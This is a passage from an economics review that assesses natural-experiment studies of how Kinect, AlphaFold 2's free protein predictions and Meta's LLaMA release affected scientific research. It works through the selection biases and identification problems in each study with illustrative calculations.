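To measure topics, they counted words that had not appeared in the abstracts of Landsat papers during the commercial period. Newcomers introduced 2.49 such words per paper, compared with 1.73 for established users. The newcomers' words were also more closely related to one another, which suggests that they belonged to new topics and were not just odd vocabulary. One cluster concerned *Oncomelania*, a freshwater snail that spreads the parasitic disease schistosomiasis. Researchers in China had used Landsat to study where the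 disease spreads in Sichuan province.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence on the amount of research. Nagaraj and colleagues call their estimates for study locations descriptive rather than causal, because those estimates don't use the comparison between well-covered and poorly covered blocks. Every field gains new authors over a decade as students graduate and older scientists retire, and science was expanding quickly in China and other countries in these years. New researchers also entered after the mouse agreements, but the mice whose terms had not changed provided an estimate of how much entry to expect without the agreements. A similar test for Landsat would check whether newcomers and poorer countries increased their share of other environmental research by as much.

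### A games accessory in the laboratory

Microsoft launched Kinect on 4 November 2010 as an add-on for its Xbox 360 games console. It let people control games by moving their bodies, without holding anything. To do this, it had to measure the distance to objects in a room and track their movements in three dimensions, which is also a central problem in computer vision, the study of how computers can interpret images.

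Before Kinect, researchers either wrote software to infer depth from flat images or bought early 3D cameras, which had low resolution and were sensitive to lighting. Either way, they usually had to write more code to clean the data and track movement. Kinect did much of this itself, although it worked poorly in bright sunlight.

Kinect was designed to work only with the Xbox. On launch day Adafruit, a company that makes electronics kits, offered $1,000 for an openly shared driver, software that would let other devices read its data. Microsoft threatened legal action, and Adafruit doubled the prize. A Spanish student, Héctor Martín, won it a week after the launch with a Kinect he had bought that morning. Within ten days of his driver's release, Microsoft announced it would not take action against people who adapted the device.

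A tool made for another market is a good access shock because demand from researchers did not cause its release. NIH had negotiated with DuPont under pressure from scientists, whereas Microsoft was competing with Nintendo and Sony for gamers and would have launched Kinect at the same time and price even if no scientist had wanted one. Researchers also had little chance to postpone projects to wait for it, because they did not know it would become usable outside the Xbox.

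Despite its origin, Kinect still had some connection to motion-sensing research. It depended on progress in sensing and pattern recognition, which might have increased that research even without Kinect.

### Output, topics and coauthors

Furman and Teodoridis (2020), in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories*, compared researchers' work in the four years before Kinect's launch with their work in the four years after it. They used papers in the database of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which covers computer science and electrical engineering. They studied 12,549 people who had published on motion sensing before Kinect and 9,590 who first did so afterwards, and drew comparison researchers from a pool of about 160,000 others.

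Furman and Teodoridis grouped researchers who had similar records before the launch and compared them within each group, a method called coarsened exact matching. The records covered each researcher's citation-weighted output and number of coauthors in each of the four preceding years, and the range of subjects they worked on. For people who entered motion sensing later, the matching also included how closely coauthorship linked them to researchers already in the field.

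They measured topics with a model that groups words that tend to appear together in abstracts. The model produced about 50 topics a year. The table shows the estimated increases relative to the matched researchers.

| Outcome per year | Already in motion sensing | Entered after Kinect | Entered after Kinect, leaving out motion-sensing papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 9% | 65% | 36% |
| Topics, added up across papers | 8% | 65% | 36% |
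| Different topics | 5% | 43% | 21% |
| New coauthors | 5% | 59% | 30% |

Furman and Teodoridis conclude that Kinect made researchers more productive and led them to explore more widely. They give the example of an engineer who had worked on sound waves and went on to detect seizures in infants by combining audio with video.

The evidence for wider exploration is weaker than it looks, because someone who writes more papers will usually cover more topics and work with more new people. In every column, the sum of each paper's topic count rose by about the same percentage as the number of papers, so each paper covered about as many topics as before. The numbers of different topics and new coauthors rose by a smaller percentage than the number of papers. Researchers did cover more topics and work with more new coauthors each year, but the figures don't show that they explored more widely per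 paper.

In *Understanding Team Knowledge Production*, Teodoridis (2018) found that the fall in the cost of motion sensing made specialists in it less necessary to a team. Specialists from other areas joined instead, by collaborating with generalists, who have broader knowledge. For example, a rehabilitation project might once have needed an expert to turn camera images into measurements of movement. Once Kinect supplied those measurements, a generalist who understood both the device and the medical problem could work directly with a rehabilitation specialist.

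### How the later entrants were selected

The 65 percent estimate has a serious problem because Furman and Teodoridis identified the later entrants by what they published after the launch. Anyone who stopped publishing in 2011 could not be in this group, and people who published a lot were more likely to be. If each paper has a 5 percent chance of being about motion sensing, somebody who writes eight papers has a 34 percent chance of writing at least one on the subject, and somebody who writes two has a 10 percent chance.

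A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that Kinect had no effect on anyone's output and that every paper had the same small chance of being about motion sensing. The comparison researchers averaged 1.02 papers a year after the launch, with a standard deviation of 1.47. Over four years that is a mean of 4.1 and, if output in different years is unrelated, a variance of 8.6. Because a person's chance of selection rises in proportion to the number of papers, the people selected would average:

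mean + variance / mean = 4.1 + 8.6 / 4.1 = 6.2 papers

That is about 50 percent more than the comparison group, even assuming Kinect had no effect. The later entrants actually averaged 6.7. Without the one motion-sensing paper that qualified each person, the no-effect average falls to 5.2 papers, about 27 percent more than the comparison group. Furman and Teodoridis estimated a 36 percent increase in these other papers. They take it as a sign that the benefit spread beyond direct use of the sensor, but selection could produce most of it.

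The size of this bias is uncertain. Matching on earlier output reduces it by making the researchers more alike, but lasting differences in productivity that the matching missed would increase it. The event study can't detect the bias, because selection on papers published from 2011 onwards would produce the same pattern of no difference before the launch and a jump immediately afterwards.

The 9 percent estimate avoids this problem because those researchers had entered the field before anyone could use Kinect. Its rough 95 percent interval is 5 to 12 percent. This is the more reliable of the two estimates, but it covers only people who already had the skills Kinect partly replaced, so newcomers could well have gained more.

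### Price, publicity and the growth of computer vision

Other changes in computer vision could still bias the 9 percent figure. From 2012, researchers rapidly adopted neural networks that recognised images far better than earlier methods. Motion-sensing researchers were well placed to benefit, while many of the comparison researchers worked in unrelated parts of engineering. A comparison with areas of computer vision that had no use for a depth sensor would be more convincing.

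From 2007 to 2010, about 1 percent of authors new to the database had a motion-sensing paper in their first year. The share rose to 1.3 percent in 2011 and 2.5 percent in 2014. The new neural networks came too late to explain the first increase, but they may have contributed to the later growth.

Even if Kinect caused the whole gain, its low price was only one of several possible reasons. The device was also easier to use than the earlier cameras and produced better data, and its launch drew enormous publicity. Furman and Teodoridis argue that automation mattered most, because a well-funded vision laboratory could already afford a $10,000 camera. Consistent with this, wealthy universities and companies had some of the largest increases in highly cited motion-sensing papers, as did lower-ranked universities. But they acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of automation from those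 of price and publicity, so we can't use their results to predict what a subsidy for the older cameras would have achieved.

A better test of the effect on outsiders would select them by their links to motion sensing before the launch. Furman and Teodoridis had already sorted researchers by how closely coauthorship linked them to the field. An economist could compare all the researchers with close links to those with more distant ones, whether or not they later used Kinect. The average effect would be much smaller, because most of the closely linked researchers would never have used the device. If one in ten used it and gained 30 percent, the group's output would rise by 3 percent, assuming each member had the same output before the launch. Detecting such a small difference takes a very large sample, but the IEEE data contain more than 180,000 eligible researchers.

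## AlphaFold's free protein predictions

AlphaFold 2 is an AI system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the order of its building blocks. In July 2021 its developer, Google DeepMind, released the code and about 365,000 predicted shapes for free. Like the Kinect launch, the release became available to every scientist at once, so economists had to decide which proteins, fields or people it affected most. They made different choices, and their estimates of its effect on experimental work on protein shapes range from no change to an increase of almost half.

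### What AlphaFold 2 predicts

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, called its structure. The structure largely determines what the protein does in a cell and which drugs can attach to it. The order of the amino acids, called the sequence, is cheap to find because DNA encodes it, and public databases hold hundreds of millions of sequences. Finding the structure by experiment can take years and cost $100,000 or more (Hill and Stein, 2026, *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*).

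The most common method for finding a protein's shape is X-ray crystallography. Biologists grow the protein into a crystal, fire X-rays at it and work out the shape from how the rays scatter. A newer method, cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM), combines images of many frozen copies of the protein. Biologists deposit the results in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that covers less than 0.1 percent of known proteins.

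Since 1994, the organisers of the CASP contest have asked teams to predict protein structures that experimenters have solved but not yet published. They treat a score of 90 out of 100 as equal to an experimental result. Winning teams rarely averaged more than 40 before 2018, when the first AlphaFold averaged nearly 60. AlphaFold 2 averaged nearly 90 in 2020. It relies mainly on comparing related sequences from many species, because amino acids that tend to change together over evolution are probably close together in the folded protein. It also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, and the predicted path of the chain is usually reliable where the score is above 70.

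AlphaFold's predictions cannot replace every experiment. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 predictions with experimental structures, in which roughly 10 percent of the amino acids placed with very high confidence were in the wrong position. AlphaFold 2 also tends to predict a protein's default shape, but biologists often need the shape the protein takes when it binds to a drug or another protein.

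### How sharp the shock was

The release has several advantages as a natural experiment on access. AlphaFold 2's accuracy surprised structural biologists, so few could have planned for it. DeepMind also ran the system and put the predicted structures in an open database, so biologists needed neither money nor programming skill to look one up. NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* describes the release as one of the most discrete and well-defined AI shocks to any scientific field.

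AlphaFold's predictions became available in stages. DeepMind announced its CASP result in November 2020, eight months before the July 2021 release, so some laboratories could have postponed projects. The database gained another 560,000 structures in December 2021 and grew to more than 200 million in July 2022. Over the same period, Covid-19 was disrupting laboratories and cryo-EM was spreading quickly. A simple before-and-after comparison could not separate the effects of these changes.

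### Experimental structures after the release

Hill and Stein counted 61,638 protein structures that laboratories deposited from 2017 to early 2024, excluding near-duplicates and coronavirus proteins. After the release of AlphaFold's predictions in July 2021, deposits continued at the same rate or slightly faster. More than 60 percent of the deposits near the end of the period used data collected since the release, so laboratories were not merely finishing old projects. *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science* also kept publishing structures at about the same rate.

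Experimenters seem to have moved only slightly toward proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly. The average confidence score of the proteins they solved fell by only one point, against a standard deviation of more than ten. Hill and Stein note that another economist, Qian, found a clearer move away from very well-predicted proteins within narrow classes.

The number of deposits has no comparison group. It would have stayed level if AlphaFold had no effect, but also if predictions made some experiments unnecessary while better microscopes made others possible. The level number is therefore stronger evidence that experimental work did not collapse than that AlphaFold had no effect.

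The change in how biologists solved structures is much clearer. In crystallography, the scattered X-rays carry only part of the information needed to work out a protein's shape. Most crystallographers supply the rest by molecular replacement, in which they start from the known structure of a similar protein and correct it to fit their data. As a rule of thumb, the two proteins must share at least 30 percent of their sequence. Before AlphaFold, a biologist with an unusual protein often had no similar structure to start from and needed a slower method.

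| Similarity to the nearest protein already solved | Share using molecular replacement before July 2021 | Increase afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None detectable | Just under 50% | 21 percentage points |
| Up to 33% | Just over 70% | 12 points |
| Above 33% | About 90% or more | 5 to 7 points |

Some of the 21 points may reflect a general move towards the method. Subtracting the increase among proteins with close relatives leaves about 15 points. That is probably too low, since nearly all structures of those proteins already relied on the method, leaving little room for an increase.

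Researchers who deposit a protein structure usually name the template they started from, which gives unusually direct evidence of whether they used AlphaFold. Hill and Stein looked at structures solved by molecular replacement with a named template. By early 2024, the template was an AlphaFold prediction for more than half of the proteins that had no close relative with a solved structure, compared with about 10 percent of the others.

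### Research on proteins that nobody had solved

The release provided a lot of new information about some proteins but little about those whose structures had already been solved by experiment. Hill and Stein used this difference to study 546,646 proteins in SwissProt, a catalogue in which trained biologists link each protein to the important papers about it. The comparison group is the roughly 8 percent that had an experimental structure before the release. The outcome is the number of papers on each protein per year from 2017 to 2024, excluding papers that report a structure.

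One of these papers came from the biochemist Andrea Pauli, who studies how sperm and egg fuse in zebrafish. Her group knew that an egg protein called Bouncer was essential but did not know how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold had predicted the structure of Tmem81, a protein with no known role in reproduction. The group used this prediction to propose that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins form a complex that recognises Bouncer, then tested the proposal in the laboratory.

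Across the catalogue, papers on unsolved proteins increased by 16 to 25 percent relative to papers on solved ones, depending on how one counts papers that cover several proteins. By 2024 the gap had reached 35 to 40 percent. The two groups had followed similar trends from 2017 to 2020. Solved proteins started with 9 to 18 times as many papers each, so Hill and Stein compared growth rates instead of absolute changes.

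A relative increase of 22 percent can occur without more research in total. Each unsolved protein attracts few papers, but there are so many of them that solved and unsolved proteins had very roughly equal totals. If scientists shifted a tenth of their work on solved proteins to unsolved ones, papers on solved proteins would fall by 10 percent and papers on unsolved proteins would rise by about 10 percent. The ratio of unsolved to solved papers would then rise by about 22 percent (1.10/0.90 = 1.22).

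Citations to AlphaFold are also surprisingly rare. Only about 2 percent of all protein papers in 2024 cited any of the three main AlphaFold papers. The rate was about 50 percent higher for unsolved proteins than for solved ones, which supports a link, but it was still no more than about 3 percent. If the release raised work on unsolved proteins by 35 to 40 percent in 2024, more than a quarter of that year's papers on them would not exist without it. Either most scientists who benefited did not cite AlphaFold, which Hill and Stein think is possible, or something else caused much of the increase.

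A robustness check raises a similar doubt. Hill and Stein also counted a protein as solved if someone had solved a relative that shared at least 30 percent of its sequence. The unsolved group then included only the proteins biologists had known least about, so the estimate should have risen if missing structures had held research back. Instead, it fell to between 7 and 17 percent. Research on proteins with a solved relative must therefore also have increased relative to research on proteins that had themselves been solved, although a prediction added less to what biologists knew about them.

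DeepMind did not publish predictions for proteins with fewer than 15 amino acids, which allows a separate test. Among short unsolved proteins, research on those with a prediction rose about fourteenfold relative to those without one. The interval for 2024 runs from twofold to 200-fold, so this result is evidence that predictions increased research but gives almost no information about the size of the increase.

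Published tests of whether drug-like molecules bind to the unsolved proteins did not detectably increase. This estimate is also imprecise, because only 1 percent of the proteins had any such test and drug companies keep many of their tests private. Hill and Stein suggest that a structure is not enough to start a drug search when nobody knows what the protein does in a disease.

### Proteins with better and worse predictions

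Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, compared proteins by how well AlphaFold predicted them. They measured this by coverage, the share of a protein's amino acids with a confidence score of at least 70. Coverage averaged 87 percent across 530,495 proteins. They tested whether experimental deposits grew more for better-covered proteins after 2021. Their main models use protein and year fixed effects and allow the influence of seven traits, such as a protein's length and earlier popularity, to change after the release.

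| Type of deposit | Estimated change, full coverage relative to none |
|---|---|
| All deposits | +41% |
| Further structures of proteins solved before 2017 | +64% |
| First structures of unsolved proteins | −31% |
| New shapes of proteins already in the archive | +41% |
| First structure in a group of similar sequences | −49% |
| Overall folds new to the archive | −62% |

Few proteins have coverage near zero, so the contrast in the table is extreme. Moving from the bottom to the top quarter of coverage raises total deposits by 14 percent and deposits of additional structures for already solved proteins by 21 percent.

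Mohnen and Gans explain the pattern by two opposing effects. A prediction provides part of what a first experiment would have shown, which makes that experiment less worthwhile. But it also gives laboratories a starting point for studying how a protein changes shape or binds to a drug, which makes those experiments cheaper.

Coverage is far from random because AlphaFold does best on proteins with many known relatives and worst on floppy ones, which are also hard to study by experiment. In the raw data, total deposits rose most for the proteins with the lowest coverage. They rose more for proteins with higher coverage only after the adjustments. Mohnen and Gans attribute the raw pattern to cryo-EM, which made large proteins and those embedded in cell membranes easier to solve. This explanation is reasonable, but it means the 41 percent figure depends on how well the adjustments capture the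 spread of cryo-EM. The increase in further structures of solved proteins is more credible because it also appears in the raw data.

The decline in first structures is the least secure of the three main results. Mohnen and Gans still found a significant decline when they used a false release date of 2016, so part of the decline had begun before AlphaFold 2.

These estimates are also hard to reconcile with the flat count of deposits. With average coverage of 87 percent, an increase of 41 percent at full coverage would imply roughly a third more deposits overall. For the count to stay flat, deposits would have had to fall by about a quarter without AlphaFold, and nobody has shown that they would have. Timing explains part of the gap, since Mohnen and Gans have data to 2025 and their estimates grow each year. More importantly, their year fixed effects remove any change common to all proteins.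 If laboratories with fixed staff and equipment moved from poorly covered proteins to well-covered ones, the estimated effect would be large even though total deposits stayed the same.

### Whether experiments moved towards unfamiliar proteins

In *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about first structures. They called a structure novel if nobody had deposited one with a similar sequence more than a year earlier. The novel share of projects had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year but stopped falling after the release. By late 2024 it was 4.4 points above the old trend. The change was concentrated among proteins that AlphaFold predicts confidently, the same group in which Mohnen and Gans found fewer first structures.

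The 4.4-point estimate assumes that the share would have kept falling by 1.2 points a year. Over three and a half years, that projected decline accounts for 4.2 of the 4.4 points. A falling share has to level off at some point, and this one could have done so around 2021 for reasons unrelated to AlphaFold.

Sun and colleagues also report that papers citing AlphaFold covered 38 percent more novel sequences than papers that did not. But the templates show that biologists need AlphaFold most when they work on unfamiliar proteins, so citing papers would contain more novel proteins even if the release had not changed anyone's choice of project. Given this and the earlier decline in the other study, it's still unclear whether AlphaFold has moved experiments towards unfamiliar proteins or away from them.

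Sun and colleagues also looked at papers that use structures without producing them, which they identified with a language model. By 2025, the share of these papers about genes without an experimental structure was 5.6 percentage points above trend. A subtler problem with this result is that the share could rise because biologists changed their methods, even if they kept the same topics. Before 2021, a biologist working on such a gene had no structure of it to use, so the paper would often have fallen outside the group. Once a prediction was available, the same biologist could use it in a paper about the same gene, and that paper would be counted. Hill and Stein avoid this problem by counting papers whether or not they use a structure, so their result is better evidence that other protein research changed direction.

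### Comparing fields and universities

*The Impacts of AI at Scale* (Yu, 2026) defines the affected group by profession, comparing structural biologists with life scientists in other fields, whether or not they used AlphaFold. Structural biologists did not publish more papers after the release, but their new projects received 10 percent more citations and their publications in high-impact journals rose by 4 percent. They also moved away from their earlier lines of research.

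The comparison group, other life scientists, had access to the same predictions. If they also benefited, as the results for unsolved proteins suggest, the comparison understates the release's full effect. It might overstate the gain in quality, because citations also reflect attention, and AlphaFold drew a lot of attention to structural biology.

Yu found that the benefits were uneven. Highly cited scientists were twice as likely as less-cited ones to use AlphaFold successfully, and the citation gap between the two groups widened. Papers on protein structures also came to have more experienced leading authors on average. Scientists still need skills, ideas and laboratories to make use of a free resource.

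*AI-qualizing Science* (Divakaruni, Bares and Phalippou, 2025) compared universities and reached a more egalitarian conclusion. It ranked 500 universities by earlier citations and divided them into four groups that each produced a quarter of the papers in 17 top journals. The lowest-ranked group's share of structural biology papers in those journals rose from about 24 percent to 30 percent by 2023.

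But about five of those six points came within two years of the first AlphaFold's success in December 2018. DeepMind had not yet published a database of predictions, so free access to structures cannot explain most of the rise. The main regressions also date the treatment from 2019. The timing is more consistent with an effect of free access for other protein research. The group's share stayed level after the first AlphaFold and rose from 26 to 30 percent in the two years after AlphaFold 2.

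Divakaruni and colleagues found no similar change in papers unrelated to proteins or in less prestigious protein journals. This makes a general improvement at lower-ranked universities a less likely explanation, but other changes in protein research, such as wider access to cryo-EM, could still explain the result. The two studies don't strictly conflict, since famous scientists can gain most within a field while lower-ranked universities gain as institutions. But the evidence that these universities benefited is weaker, because so much of the change came early.

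### Comparing adopters with non-adopters

The largest figures come from comparing people who use AlphaFold with people who don't. In *AI in Science*, a study from the innovation policy group Innovation Growth Lab, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) used citations to identify researchers who build on AlphaFold 2 and compared them with others in structural biology. The adopters' rate of depositing experimental structures rose by 45 to 49 percent more than the others' did. On the study's web page, the group acknowledges support from Google DeepMind and says it kept full control of the method and analysis.

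Google DeepMind (2025) described this result as an increase of over 40 percent in submissions of novel structures. But the 45 to 49 percent figure in the report covers all experimental structures, and novelty is a separate finding.

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers on their earlier records and used fixed effects, but neither step can account for a laboratory that was about to produce more structures anyway because it had just won a large grant or hired a skilled crystallographer. As with the later Kinect entrants, some people may also count as adopters because of what they produced. A biologist who solves a structure in 2023 has good reason to cite AlphaFold, while one who spends the year writing reviews may not.

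The other results fit this worry. Adopters published only 2.5 percent more papers, and people who adopted other new methods in structural biology mostly showed similar gains, as one would expect if productive scientists tend to pick up new methods. That tendency doesn't explain everything, because deposits increased more with AlphaFold than with the other methods. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson acknowledge that they cannot rule out selection, and that a citation shows exposure to a technology more than regular use of it.

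Sun and colleagues show that biologists who used AlphaFold worked on harder proteins than those who didn't. Structures from papers that cite AlphaFold fit their experimental data less well, but those papers also started from poorer X-ray data, which AlphaFold could hardly have caused. Among structures with equally good data, the difference in fit disappears, so it doesn't show that AlphaFold lowered quality.

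*The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AlphaFold led structural biologists to work with computer scientists. It compared 692 laboratory heads who published an AlphaFold paper after 2020 with 2,822 who did not. Collaboration with computer scientists increased by only 0.48 percent. One likely reason is that a free database of finished predictions lets biologists use the results without a computer scientist's help.

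That study probably counts some AlphaFold users as non-adopters. Zhao and colleagues identified adopters by searching for papers with "AlphaFold" in the title, abstract or keywords, then kept the 1,247 papers that had used it. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found nearly 41,000 papers that cite AlphaFold 2, about two thirds of them for its methods. Even allowing for the later date of that count and for loose citations, many of the 2,822 "non-adopters" must have had some contact with the tool. This would push the estimated difference towards zero. The study also starts from the first AlphaFold's publication in January 2020, a year and a half before the predictions became available.

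### How adopters can gain while the total stays the same

Suppose a field has 100 laboratories that each deposit 10 structures a year. After a free tool appears, 25 of them adopt it.

| | Deposits per laboratory before | After | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 adopters | 10 | 13 | 250 | 325 |
| 75 others | 10 | 9 | 750 | 675 |
| Whole field | 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Adopters' deposits rose 30 percent while the others' fell 10 percent, so the difference-in-differences ratio is 1.3/0.9, or 1.44. One could correctly report either that adopters increased their deposits by 44 percent relative to the others or that the field's output did not change.

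At least two explanations fit this table, and the counts alone can't distinguish between them. One is a selection effect, in which the tool makes no difference and the 25 laboratories were already growing, which is also why they had the staff to try something new. The other is a movement of effort, in which the tool makes adopters more productive and they attract students, grants and time on shared X-ray machines that would have gone to the other 75.

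If the tool instead raised the adopters' output by 44 percent and had no effect on anyone else's, the field would deposit 1,110 structures, an increase of 11 percent. The flat count in the Protein Data Bank doesn't fully rule this out, because deposits might have fallen without the tool. But it does mean that multiplying the adopters' 45 percent by the number of users is not a reliable estimate of additional science.

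### Access and use as different treatments

The studies also disagree because some estimate the effect of access and others the effect of use.

| Study | Affected group | Comparison group | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill and Stein | Proteins without an experimental structure | Proteins with one | Access to new information |
| Mohnen and Gans | Proteins with high coverage | Proteins with low coverage | Access to better predictions |
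| Yu | Structural biologists | Other life scientists | Access, weighted by relevance |
| Divakaruni and colleagues | Lower-ranked universities | Top-ranked universities | Access, weighted by need |
| Ampudia Vicente and Richardson | Researchers who cite AlphaFold 2 | Other structural biology researchers | Use, as measured by citations |
| Zhao and colleagues | Laboratory heads with an AlphaFold paper | Those without one | Use, as confirmed in papers |

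DeepMind chose the date when everyone gained access to the predictions, while each scientist decides whether to use them, so access is much closer to a natural experiment than use is. Developers and funders also control access, so the effect of access is the relevant estimate when they decide whether to release a resource. A scientist deciding whether to learn the tool would want to know the effect of using it.

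If one scientist in five uses a resource and the field's citations rise by 10 percent, the average gain among users is 10/0.20 = 50 percent, assuming that users started at the same level as everyone else and that non-users are unaffected. This is the same division as in the patent-examiner study. The assumption about non-users is doubtful here, because they compete with users for journal space and equipment and may benefit from structures that users solve.

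### Why the method changed more than the volume

Total deposits and structural biologists' publications barely changed after the release, even though predictions became the usual template for crystallographers working on unfamiliar proteins. This is partly because biologists can use a template only after they have made the protein, purified it and grown a crystal that scatters X-rays well. Mohnen and Gans report that in a large US programme from 2000 to 2017, set up to solve structures quickly, fewer than 3 percent of the chosen proteins ended up as deposited structures. AlphaFold can help to design the protein sample, but as a template it helps only with the few proteins that get through the earlier stages. A laboratory could save weeks on each of these and still deposit about the same number a year.

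Counting deposits or papers would therefore miss most of what biologists did with the resource. The record of templates captures that use because it measures the step that AlphaFold changed. To estimate the benefit of this change in method, an economist would also need to know how much time each template saved and what biologists did with that time.

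## The release of LLaMA and the work of AI researchers

In February 2023, Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models that approved researchers could download and run on their own computers. In *Open Sourcing GPTs*, a January 2025 paper on why companies give advanced models away, Habibi found that language-model researchers became significantly more active on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, after the release. Habibi warns that the data and design do not support strong causal claims. The warning is justified because researchers got LLaMA at different times and OpenAI launched GPT-4, a more capable model, 18 days after Meta's announcement.

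### Access on request, then a leak

A language model predicts the next word of a text, using billions of numbers called parameters or weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, retrain it on new text or examine how it works inside. In *Introducing LLaMA* (24 February 2023), Meta offered the model in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters. The licence ruled out commercial use. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry had to apply for access, and Meta decided case by case.

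Meta's control over access lasted about a week. According to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, someone on the 4chan forum posted a torrent file for downloading the model on 3 March. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. Two senators from the US Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) later asked Meta how many researchers it had approved and how it had chosen them.

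An economist could date the treatment from the announcement of LLaMA on 24 February 2023, from each researcher's approval for access, or from the leak of the weights on 3 March. Suppose that having the weights raises researchers' activity by 10 percent, and that hardly anyone had them before the leak. A study that dates the treatment from the announcement and follows researchers for the next 17 days would include only 11 days of access, so it would estimate an effect of about 6.5 percent.

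The announcement could also have changed research before anyone had the weights. Meta published a paper and code with it, and pointed out that smaller models trained on more text are easier to retrain. Researchers could act on that point using another model. Any increase in the first week might therefore come from the published ideas, which Meta could have shared without releasing LLaMA.

The leak also gave researchers who used the leaked copy without a licence a reason to keep their code private, much as biologists with unlicensed OncoMice had reason not to draw attention to them. If some LLaMA users did this, the increase in public activity would understate the full increase.

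### Following researchers on GitHub

Habibi used the links between papers and code repositories to combine publication records in AI and machine learning with GitHub data. Researchers who work on language models can be identified from their publications and their daily activity followed on GitHub, so one can look for an effect within weeks, long before new papers appear.

Researchers in other branches of AI are the natural comparison group because they use similar tools and submit to many of the same conferences. But they could also download LLaMA, and some had uses for it. For example, a computer-vision researcher might connect it to an image model. If the comparison group also benefits, the estimate of LLaMA's effect is too low.

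A bigger worry is that the two groups' activity was probably already diverging before the release. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and interest in language models was growing fast when LLaMA came out. If language-model researchers' activity was already growing by 1 percent a week relative to everyone else's, it would be about 8 percent higher in the eight weeks after the release than in the eight weeks before, even if LLaMA had no effect.

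Habibi made both weekly and daily estimates. The estimated increase leaves out the week of the release, when activity dipped. This is defensible because researchers may have spent those days reading about LLaMA and applying for access. But if they postponed coding from that week to the next ones, leaving out the dip counts the postponed work as new work. For example, a hypothetical researcher makes 20 contributions a week before the release, 17 in the release week and 22 in each of the next three weeks. Activity rises by 10 percent if the release week is left out, but by less than 4 percent if it is included, because the average over the four weeks is 20.75.

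### The 17 days before GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March. Language-model researchers had more reason than other AI researchers to test it, write software around it and compare their own models with it. Difference-in-differences can't separate the effect of GPT-4 from that of LLaMA, because both affected the same group at almost the same time.

One of Habibi's tests stops on 13 March, 17 days after LLaMA's release, to exclude GPT-4's launch. That leaves only 11 days after the leak, in which people can install a model, adapt existing software to it and report bugs, but can hardly finish a research project. The test is therefore too short to show whether a rise in activity could be the start of a lasting increase in research or a burst of curiosity that faded by April.

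Even the short window includes other events. On 1 March, OpenAI began selling cheap access to the model behind ChatGPT through an API, an interface that lets programs send requests to the company's computers. Language-model researchers would have been among the first to try it. A longer study can show whether the increase lasted, but it mixes the effects of LLaMA with those of GPT-4.

A better test would be to check what the researchers were working on. If LLaMA caused the increase, the increase should appear mainly in repositories that load LLaMA's weights or adapt its code, and not in those that only call OpenAI's models. Even then, not all of the LLaMA projects would be additional research, because some people would have switched from BLOOM or OPT, two earlier language models whose weights researchers could already get.

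### What GitHub contributions measure

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) divides GitHub activity into productivity and knowledge sharing. Productivity covers activities that add directly to a project, which are creating a repository, saving a change to the code (a "commit") and proposing a change to a shared project (a "pull request"). Knowledge sharing covers reviewing other people's changes, reporting problems and joining discussions.

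The same number of commits can reflect very different amounts of work. One researcher may commit a change every ten minutes and another once a day. A fixed effect for each researcher removes that difference if their habits stay the same, but a new model can change those habits. Adapting a program to load LLaMA may take a dozen small commits, while a week spent working out why a model gives false answers may produce none.

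Yeverechyahu, Mayya and Oestreicher-Singer (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models on Open-Source Innovation*, argue that studies of open-source work should separate contributions by how much thought they demand. A total count would hide the difference between developing substantial new features and routine maintenance. They used the October 2021 launch of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant that supported the programming language Python but not R, as a natural experiment. They conclude that open-source platforms need deliberate incentives for people to develop substantial new features.

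GitHub data also miss research done elsewhere. Many academics keep their code private until a paper is ready, and companies often never publish theirs. Theoretical work leaves little trace. Because the sample depends on papers with linked repositories, it leaves out people who don't share code, who may also have been less likely to use a downloadable model. GitHub activity is a reasonable early sign that researchers are using a release, but nobody has established how many extra commits correspond to an extra finding.

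### Later natural experiments

There appears to be no later natural experiment on how an open-weight release affected research. *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025) used the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of an open-weight model in January 2025, but measured the effect on share prices, not on research. Shares in US companies with high exposure to generative AI before the release gained 1.2 percent relative to those in companies with low exposure, after allowing for normal market movements. Investors evidently expected cheaper AI to help the companies with high exposure.

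The closest evidence on research-like work comes from Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT in spring 2023. Bonabi and colleagues compared open-source developers in Italy with those in France and Portugal, 88,022 people in all, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. When the Italian developers lost access, their productivity fell by 6.4 percent and their use of new programming languages by 8.4 percent. Their knowledge sharing rose by 9.6 percent when access returned.

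Italy's ChatGPT ban has a clear advantage over LLaMA's release because it started and ended on known dates and affected only one country. The 6.4 percent loss is an average over all Italian developers in the sample, including those who had never used ChatGPT. If a third of the developers had been using it, the loss among users would be about 19 percent, assuming everyone started at the same level. That is believable, since Bonabi and colleagues cite a field experiment in which Copilot users completed about 26 percent more tasks. If only a tenth had been using it, the loss among users would be 64 percent, which is hard to believe.

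An earlier study of the same ban, by Kreitmeir and Raschky, reached a different result. According to Bonabi and colleagues, it compared the four days before and after the ban and found no significant overall effect on the amount or quality of developers' work, though less experienced developers improved. Bonabi and colleagues reply that a few days are too short for software projects, which move through cycles of design, coding and testing. That is reasonable, but a longer period also leaves more time for holidays and other national events to affect the results. Because the ban affected only one country, studying a large number of developers does not reduce this risk.

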